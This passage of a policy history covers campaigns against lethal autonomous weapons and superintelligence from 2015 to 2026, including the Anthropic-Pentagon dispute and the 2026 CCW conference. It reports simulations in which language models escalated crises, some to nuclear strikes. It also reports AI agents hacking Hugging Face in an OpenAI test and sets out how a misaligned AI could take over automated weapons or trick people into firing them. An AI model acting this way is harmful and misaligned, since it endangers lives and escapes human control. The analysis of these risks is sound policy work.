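FLI's own contribution that year was a pledge, announced by Max Tegmark at an AI conference in Stockholm on 18 July. Signatories promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Conn (2018), in *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*, counted 2,400 individuals and more than 160 companies and organisations, including Google DeepMind. By April 2026, Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) showed a total of 5,218. Signatories of the July 2015 letter had asked governments to act, whereas those who signed the pledge made a commitment themselves. But the pledge created no body to check compliance and no penalty for breaking it, and it required no change from researchers who had never meant to build weapons.

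Tegmark used the launch to call for a treaty like the one on biological weapons. He said that AI weapons were "as disgusting and destabilizing as bioweapons" and that governments should deal with them in the same way. The pledge is worded more cautiously. Its signatories accept that autonomous weapons differ greatly from nuclear, chemical and biological ones, and that the world lacks the technical tools and institutions to manage a race to build them. The comparison with bioweapons therefore supports the case for stigma better than the case for a workable treaty. In April 2018, 26 countries backed a ban, while France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States rejected negotiations on new law. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported that on 24 November 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, was still calling for negotiations on a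 legally binding instrument to start.

### Why anyone listened to AI researchers

Belfield, who worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, tried to explain why researchers had achieved as much as they had. He first treated them as an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share beliefs about their field and a political aim. Drawing on the political scientist Mai'a Cross, he listed five conditions under which such a community tends to persuade governments:

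1. The issue is uncertain and prominent.
2. The experts can reach decision-makers and understand what they want.
3. The subject is technical, respected data exist, and the experts' goals fit the norms of existing institutions.
4. The experts get involved early, or while officials are still settling technical details.
5. They are credible and more united than their opponents.

In 2020 Belfield thought that all five broadly applied to AI researchers, with one weakness on weapons. Nobody could produce figures on the humanitarian harm of weapons that armies had not yet used, whereas campaigners against landmines could count the victims. He also expected the opening to narrow as the subject became less new and more partisan.

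Belfield's second explanation was bargaining power. A company has a lot to lose when researchers leave if it cannot easily replace them. AI specialists with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year, and estimates of their number ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000. Google also depended more on the goodwill of consumers than a contractor such as Palantir did. In a small British survey, 16% of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of technology workers in general. Belfield argued that broad military use of AI needed the consent of governments, managers and staff, and that many staff were withholding theirs. He warned that staff could lose leverage if universities trained people faster than demand grew.

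### Four appeals about advanced AI

From 2023 FLI and allied groups used public pressure to campaign on advanced AI itself. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a letter FLI published in March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. FLI's staff wrote the letter after consulting Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of several other organisations. The text leaked early, and pranksters added false names. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that four experts whose work the letter cited had voiced concern. No pause followed, but FLI pointed to the attention the letter had drawn and to UNESCO, which used it to press governments for faster work on AI ethics.

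The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which FLI launched on 22 October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, with no time limit. The prohibition would stay in place until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and controlled, and the public strongly supports building it. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The organisers' allies described the demand differently. In Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Tegmark says that experts want to ban superintelligence, while Russell says that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" because it only requires adequate safety measures. By December 2026 no government had adopted the prohibition.

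Two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN in September 2025. FLI did not run the campaign. The organisers asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on enforceable limits to what AI systems may do and how people may use them. They did not endorse a particular list, but their examples included lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control and AI systems that nobody can shut down. They later held six workshops in five countries, and the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for international red lines in September 2026, according to *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). Governments will almost certainly miss the deadline. Five weeks before it, Guterres was still urging them to settle on common baselines for the most advanced systems, and the headline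 of Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) gives a date well beyond it.

The last of the four, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), came out of a meeting that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) convened in New Orleans in January 2026. Its 33 principles repeat the call for a conditional ban on superintelligence and add calls for an off-switch for powerful systems, legal liability for developers and protections for children. Trade unions, evangelical leaders and progressive groups endorsed it. Hardin (2026) reported in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* that FLI also announced an advertising campaign of up to $8 million. At its launch, the declaration had produced an unusual alliance and favourable polls but no change in the law.

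| Appeal | Date of count | Signatures | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | 31 March 2023 | over 1,800 | Reuters |
| Pause letter | August 2026 | 31,810 | Future of Life Institute |
| Statement on Superintelligence | 22 October 2025 | over 15,000 | Future of Life Institute |
| Statement on Superintelligence | July 2026 | 71,390 | The statement's website |
| Red Lines call | July 2026 | over 300 people, over 90 organisations | The call's website |
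| Pro-Human Declaration | 4 March 2026 | over 100 individuals | Hardin |

The number of signatures on the superintelligence statement is uncertain. FLI's list of open letters showed 134,015 in April 2026, but three months later the *Statement on Superintelligence* website showed little more than half that number, including 5,000 signatures from a parallel petition. FLI hides the running total for the declaration.

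### What the weapons campaign passed on

The two campaigns clearly had people in common. Russell, Tegmark and Bengio supported the 2018 *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* and all three appeals launched in 2025 and 2026. Emilia Javorsky, who had led FLI's work on autonomous weapons, helped shape the New Orleans meeting. Mark Nitzberg, the executive director of Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI, was an organiser of the Red Lines call, and his centre had signed the 2018 pledge. Some veterans of other disarmament work also joined the campaign on advanced AI, including Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons.

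The disarmament campaigners' vocabulary also spread. The Red Lines call says people may lose "meaningful human control" over advanced AI in general, and the phrase is the title of one of the Pro-Human Declaration's principles. Joe Allen, who attended the New Orleans meeting, told Nguyen that participants quickly agreed that AI alone should not run lethal weapons (*Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, 2026). The published principles do not mention autonomous weapons by name, though they oppose AI systems that can control weapons of mass destruction.

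It is harder to show that the organisers took the weapons campaign as their model, because they seldom say so. Anthony Aguirre argued in 2020 that governing autonomous weapons would set a precedent for AGI, but he was expressing a hope about treaties, and he wrote before any of these appeals existed. The 2023 letter cites human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research and eugenics as cases where society held a technology back. Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) gives as its precedent the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists set rules for experiments with recombinant DNA, and mentions autonomous weapons only as evidence that FLI also cares about present harms. Aguirre compared the 2026 declaration with FLI's 2017 Asilomar principles, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* traces the superintelligence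 statement to earlier letters about AI risk.

The mass open letter is better understood as FLI's usual tool than as something that AI safety learned from the weapons campaign. FLI published its letter on safe and beneficial AI in January 2015, six months before the letter on weapons. Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters* shows that it later used the same format for a nuclear weapons ban and for the economic effects of AI.

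The more demanding methods, personal pledges and boycotts, did not carry over. None of the four appeals includes a pledge by researchers not to build superintelligence, or a threat to boycott laboratories that try. Such a pledge would require a far greater sacrifice than the 2018 pledge did, since many of the people best placed to sign it work for companies that are trying to build superintelligence.

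That difference bears on Belfield's fifth condition, which has weakened most. AI experts no longer form one side facing sceptical officials. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all supported the Asilomar principles in 2017. In 2026 FLI invited nobody from the industry to New Orleans, because Javorsky had seen corporate interests dominate other meetings. The split between campaigners and industry is incomplete, since OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's head of information security both signed the Red Lines call.

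Advanced AI is prominent enough to meet the first condition, and the third looks somewhat closer to being met than it did for weapons, since companies now publish their own assessments of how far their models could help someone make a biological weapon. Access to governments is uneven. The Red Lines organisers have dealt with diplomats from more than twenty countries, while Aguirre told Nguyen that the US government, which could have restrained the companies, was backing them. The fourth condition is less fully met than it was, because AI has entered party politics, and FLI has responded by trying to persuade voters as well as officials.

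In early 2026, Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance from a Pentagon contract, and more than a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI urged their companies to hold to the same limits. OpenAI still made its own deal with the Pentagon. The deal does not prove that the employees failed, because they had asked for limits, not for a refusal of all military work. But the result of staff pressure was less clear than in 2018, when Google's staff wanted the company out of a particular contract and got their way.

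### A model that already fitted poorly

Any later campaigners who took Stop Killer Robots as a model were copying an approach that some of its supporters thought ill-suited to autonomous weapons. In 2020 the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer (a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control) compared the coalition with the campaigns that won bans on blinding lasers in 1995 and landmines in 1997. They credited it with getting autonomous weapons onto the UN's agenda, but argued that it had copied too much from those earlier campaigns.

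Autonomous weapons cause no characteristic injury that campaigners could photograph, such as the limbs lost to landmines or the blindness caused by laser weapons. They are also harder to recognise than landmines, because engineers can add autonomy to almost any weapon, and an autonomous drone may look just like a remotely piloted one. Campaigners had succeeded in condemning landmines as indiscriminate, but better software might enable autonomous weapons to distinguish civilians from combatants. The coalition was also not ready to leave the CCW for a separate treaty process, as the landmine campaigners had done with Canada's leadership, because only 30 states supported a ban and no influential government had taken charge.

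Russell also distrusted the argument about civilians, and stressed mass killing and national self-interest instead. Rosert and Sauer preferred to stress human dignity, which they argued a machine violates by deciding to kill, however accurately it shoots. They proposed a positive duty to keep weapons under human control instead of a ban on a category of weapon, and suggested that the CCW's members decide by majority vote.

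Some of these problems recur with superintelligence, which has no victims to photograph and which outsiders cannot recognise by looking at a data centre. The organisers of the Red Lines call cite the landmine treaty as proof that middle powers and civil society can create binding law without the largest military powers. But a country that gives up landmines makes its own fields safer whatever its neighbours do, while renouncing superintelligence would not protect it if a company elsewhere built a system that nobody could control. A coalition without the United States and China could establish a norm, but most of the danger would remain.

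### What each ban would have to control

The two causes differ in ways that sometimes favour the newer one.

| | Autonomous weapons | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| What the ban covers | Weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention | Development, until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it |
| Who must comply | Armed forces and arms makers in many countries | A small number of companies, and the governments that regulate them |
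| What inspectors could check | Firing circuits, and the number of control stations per weapon | Large computing facilities and the size of training runs |
| How a violator could escape | Add autonomy through a software update | Reach the same capability with less computing, or hide the facility |

In 2023 FLI stressed that only a few companies could train systems beyond GPT-4, and said that the amount of computation in a training run was a good proxy for a system's power. Inspectors could therefore monitor something physical, which Russell's plan for weapons also tries to make possible. The Red Lines organisers suggest an independent body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. But a limit on computation only approximates what the superintelligence statement would prohibit, and neither the limit nor any inspection can determine when scientists agree that a system is safe.

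In *Deliberating Autonomous Weapons*, a 2022 exchange in Issues in Science and Technology, Robert Trager explained why verifying compliance matters so much. Great powers could accept the Biological Weapons Convention because they had nuclear weapons, which they considered more effective for the same purpose. When the Soviet Union cheated, the other members' security did not suffer greatly. In Trager's view, major powers accept only fairly unintrusive inspections, and trust them only where an undetected violation would do little damage. He expected neither the major powers nor smaller states with armed rivals to give up autonomous weapons, because these will probably do things that no other weapon can.

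Trager proposed that states first try to stop the most effective autonomous weapons from spreading, and then build norms against their use. Countries that went without the weapons would need security guarantees, similar to those some states get from nuclear-armed allies. He thought the UN meetings and the campaign still helped by creating a moral sanction, but that rivals would ignore it once advanced weapons were widespread. He acknowledged that nonproliferation was neither simple nor ideal and might fail.

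Trager's reasoning implies that a ban on superintelligence would need far stricter inspection than the Biological Weapons Convention, since a single hidden project could cause the harm. FLI answers that nobody wins by building a system that nobody can control. A government that believed this would have little reason to cheat, but one that expected to keep control would have every reason to, and might see superintelligence as an advantage with no substitute.

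Nonproliferation would not resolve that disagreement. Applied to advanced AI, it could keep dangerous models from terrorists and most states, but the companies and governments that already lead would still have them, and a loss of control could begin there. Trager's proposal covered only weapons, and he later signed the Red Lines call.

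## 2024 to 2026: military AI, arms races and loss of control

Armies, like companies, could lose control of AI. People who connect autonomous weapons with existential risk from AI describe three ways this might happen. Rivalry could make developers careless, machines could fight too fast for anyone to intervene, or a misaligned AI could take over an automated arsenal. A reader can reject one of these arguments and still accept another.

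### How a race reduces caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, sets out a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between zero and a maximum, and chooses how cautious to be on a scale from 0 to 1. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus caution finishes first. The winner's caution is the probability that its AI is safe, so a winner with a caution of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster that ruins everyone.

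A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a safe AI. The letter e stands for enmity. At 0, a team does not mind who wins. At 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. If nobody knows any team's capability, even their own, each of the n teams settles on the same level:

caution = μ ÷ (n × e), up to a maximum of 1

Enmity makes teams less cautious because losing is worse for them. Adding teams also reduces caution, because a team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins. Winning is less likely in a crowded race, but cutting corners improves a team's chances by as much as before. Teams are more cautious when μ is higher, because skill then matters more relative to risk-taking.

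What a team knows about its own strength and its rivals' affects how much risk it takes. A team that knows it is weak can win only by taking risks, and a leading team that knows a rival is close behind must give up caution to stay ahead. The table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
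| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In all four cases, teams with some knowledge of capability run more risk than teams with none. But openness is not always worse than secrecy, because at an enmity of 0.5, teams that know everyone's capability run less risk than teams that know only their own.

The main objection is that a weapons race differs from the race in the model. Armstrong and his co-authors assume a race that ends when one team wins and its AI decides everyone's future. Armies field many systems over many years, and a drone that malfunctions usually harms its owner's side first, which gives the owner a reason to be careful. Companies also race to build advanced AI for commercial reasons, whether or not armies compete over drones. In the model, military competition would matter if it brought in more teams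 or made governments more hostile to each other's success. Both effects are plausible, but the model cannot show how large they are.

### Fighting too fast for people to intervene

Commanders want weapons whose behaviour they can foresee, but an enemy who can foresee it too can exploit it, for instance by setting out decoys that always draw fire. Each side therefore has a reason to prefer systems that its opponent cannot predict. Neither side can test its software against the enemy's beforehand, so nobody knows how the two will interact. Speed makes this worse, because a side that waits for a person to approve each shot may lose to one that does not. Both sides end up with machines that people can neither predict nor stop in time, which is a loss of control even if no machine is especially intelligent. Aguirre's estimate of the added risk of nuclear war drew partly on this fear.

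However, a weapon can be unpredictable to an enemy without being unpredictable to its owner. A guard who rolls a die to choose a patrol route surprises burglars, but the employer knows that every route is on the approved list. A commander could fix the area, duration and type of target, and let the software vary its movements within those limits. This works better for one weapon than for two opposing forces, because limits on each side's machines do not determine how far an exchange will escalate. Even then, a runaway skirmish ends when the weapons run out unless leaders respond with something larger, and the danger to humanity comes mostly from that response.

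Researchers have tested how language models behave in the role of national leaders. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran simulations with five models. In each run, one model played eight imaginary nations for 14 simulated days and chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they launched nuclear weapons. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne pitted three newer models against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one tactical nuclear strike occurred in 95% of the games.

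These results are a reason not to let such models manage a crisis. They are weaker evidence about autonomous weapons, because the models were given the role of heads of state rather than control of drones. Their decisions also had no real consequences, and the researchers had written the scenarios and the options.

### Weapons for a misaligned AI

A misaligned AI could do more harm if it could fire weapons. Bogosian's reply that it would have other ways to do harm is convincing for a superintelligence but less so for a weaker system. An AI that could break into computers but not run a factory would gain a great deal from armed machines that had already been built. Automated arsenals may therefore lower the level of ability at which a misaligned AI becomes dangerous.

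A recent incident lends some support to both sides. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, recounts that AI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, during a test that OpenAI ran. The agents needed no weapons to cause trouble, as Bogosian would expect. But an AI could also break into weapons that depend on networked computers. Russell's proposal to keep the firing circuit separate from the onboard computer was meant to help inspectors, but it would also help here. An AI that had taken over a drone's software would still need the remote signal, or a person it could trick into sending one.

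### Dangers that need no advanced AI

Simmons-Edler and colleagues think autonomous weapons threaten stability even if loss of control never happens. They assume, optimistically, that the weapons will kill no more civilians than human soldiers do. When fewer soldiers are at risk, small clashes between equal powers become more likely, and any of these may grow. A strong state can attack a weak one with few deaths on its own side and little protest at home. The weak state cannot deter the attacker by killing its soldiers, so it may turn to terrorism or assassination. Better software makes this problem worse, because a more capable machine replaces more soldiers.

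As evidence that the weapons are spreading, they report that 16 countries had, by their count, at least 24 models of loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it. Like one of Aguirre's critics, they doubt that a human in the loop offers much protection, and they report that the role is already shrinking to pressing a "go" button. Their evidence that wars will become more frequent is less concrete, because they infer this from history and politics and do not measure it.

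Governments that believe a technological lead will keep them safe are a threat to open research. A lead in autonomous weapons depends on experts, data and chips, so a government that has them may restrict exports, censor publications and limit foreign collaboration. Simmons-Edler and colleagues say major Chinese universities have already been drawn into weapons programmes. They want universities and companies to state publicly how much military work they will accept, and governments to regulate weapons research and military data but not basic research or general hardware.

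That advice conflicts less than it seems to with a ban on superintelligence, which would need controls on large computing facilities. Finding a data centre is much easier than keeping an army from getting a small computing module like the Nvidia one that Russia's Lancet drone uses to track targets. It is harder to say whether states should disclose what their weapons can do, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues recommend. Disclosure could prevent misunderstandings, but in the race model a state that learns it is behind may take more risks.

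### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic, one of its suppliers, were in dispute over the reliability of AI in weapons. American defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under contract terms that always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not enforce these terms technically or see directly how the military used its model, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked for permission to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two prohibitions.

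Dario Amodei, its chief executive, explained why in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He said that the best models were "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons and that the guardrails needed for oversight did not exist. He offered to help improve reliability and accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. He did not mention extinction or AI escaping human control. His position differed greatly from that of Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty whether or not the weapons become reliable.

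The Pentagon objected mainly to a company setting limits on lawful military operations. On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic that other suppliers would never have a veto over his department. He threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk, or to use emergency powers to make it provide Claude without the limits. Three days later President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. A department memo dated 2 March added technical reasons, including a fear that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation.

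Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had acted under two laws. In August the district court in California ruled for the company on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the company had no access to its models once the military had deployed them. The court also said that the department was free to choose another supplier. But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation made under the other law (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the full appeals court on 13 October, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November.

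Anthropic cited Claude's unreliability as a reason to keep it out of autonomous weapons, but this concern also counted against the company. At a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, one judge worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and another called it "a fundamental black box". They suggested that the model's unpredictability, together with the government's distrust of the company, could justify treating Claude as a risk.

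It is unclear how far advocates on existential risk treated the dispute as their own. Hegseth linked it to their circle when he accused Anthropic of hiding behind the rhetoric of "effective altruism". *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions* reproduced Amodei's statement on the Effective Altruism Forum, but this shows little more than interest. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did civil liberties groups, retired officers, Catholic theologians and 149 former judges. That range suggests the dispute had wide appeal, much of it unrelated to extinction. FLI agreed with Anthropic about weapons, but on 18 November it published a statement in which leading figures condemned the company for racing towards AI that can build itself.

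### Two subjects at the UN in September

World leaders discussed weapons and advanced AI together at the opening of the UN General Assembly. On 21 September a UN-backed scientific panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The next day Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI and warned against killer robots in the same speech. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI that day. Euronews' *Killer robots or super intelligence?* (2026) treated the two subjects as a single dispute. On 23 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council and asked for common standards for testing models.

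FLI worked on both subjects that week but kept them largely apart. Aguirre responded to the speeches by demanding licences for AI developers, criminal liability for executives and a halt to AI that improves itself. His list did not mention weapons. Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes a forum on autonomous weapons that the organisation co-sponsored the same week with six governments, the Red Cross, the UN human rights office and The Elders, a group of former leaders. Austria's foreign minister said that the CCW's review conference in November must decide to begin negotiations. Nigeria's defence minister, Christopher Musa, wanted rules that would also assure states that restraint would not harm their security. States racing to develop advanced AI would need the same assurance, but no speaker explained how to provide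 it.

### Geneva, November 2026

The review conference opened on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, so delegates carried on informally. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reconstructs how the text then weakened. He works for Lex International, which campaigns for such rules, but his account of the result matches the news reports.

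| Stage | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term few delegates understood |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

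States accepted the last version at about 4:30 a.m. on 21 November. A group of experts will report in 2028, and the decision leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding.

The American objections are better documented than the Russian ones. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) quotes a working paper in which the United States argued that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. It also argued that nonbinding rules are quicker to adopt and update, that a treaty would create separate regimes for members and non-members, and that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians. Russell thought campaigners had invited this last argument by stressing accidents. The United States proposed five more years of work on a nonbinding instrument. Russia rejected the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation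 reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised him to agree to negotiations of any kind. Diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Stop Killer Robots criticised a "watered-down mandate". Tegmark went further in the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), calling the result an "empty agreement" and urging frustrated states to take the issue to another assembly. He also said that "slaughterbots" were already killing civilians. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) is more cautious, reporting that semi-autonomous drones are killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza while humans remain remotely in control.

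Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Negotiators told NPR that the deal was better than nothing and showed that UN disarmament could still function. The deal does give states a shared task and a date, but the 2028 deadline is only for a report, and Russia and the United States can each still block a binding text.

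### What a veto would mean for a treaty on advanced AI

Midway through the 2026 conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. In 2018, 26 had backed a ban, though the figures are not strictly comparable because a binding instrument could stop short of a ban. Still, years of campaigning won over many governments without overcoming the consensus rule. Campaigners on advanced AI would face the same obstacle in any forum that requires consensus, and the United States, where the leading models come from, would have a veto.

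Moving to another forum would help the campaign against autonomous weapons more than the campaign for a superintelligence treaty, because a weapons treaty without the United States and Russia could still bind its members' armies and restrict their exports. A superintelligence treaty without the United States would leave most of the danger in place, but the United States and China could restrain most of the leading AI developers without the consent of 126 other governments. Geneva's record is therefore stronger evidence against large consensus forums than against agreements among the few states that matter most, the kind Ruhl had preferred for military AI.

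Washington's case for nonbinding rules would also be harder to dismiss for advanced AI, because the technology changes faster than diplomats can amend a treaty. But voluntary rules without inspection give governments little assurance that their rivals are being careful, and each government would still have the incentive to cut corners that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman described.
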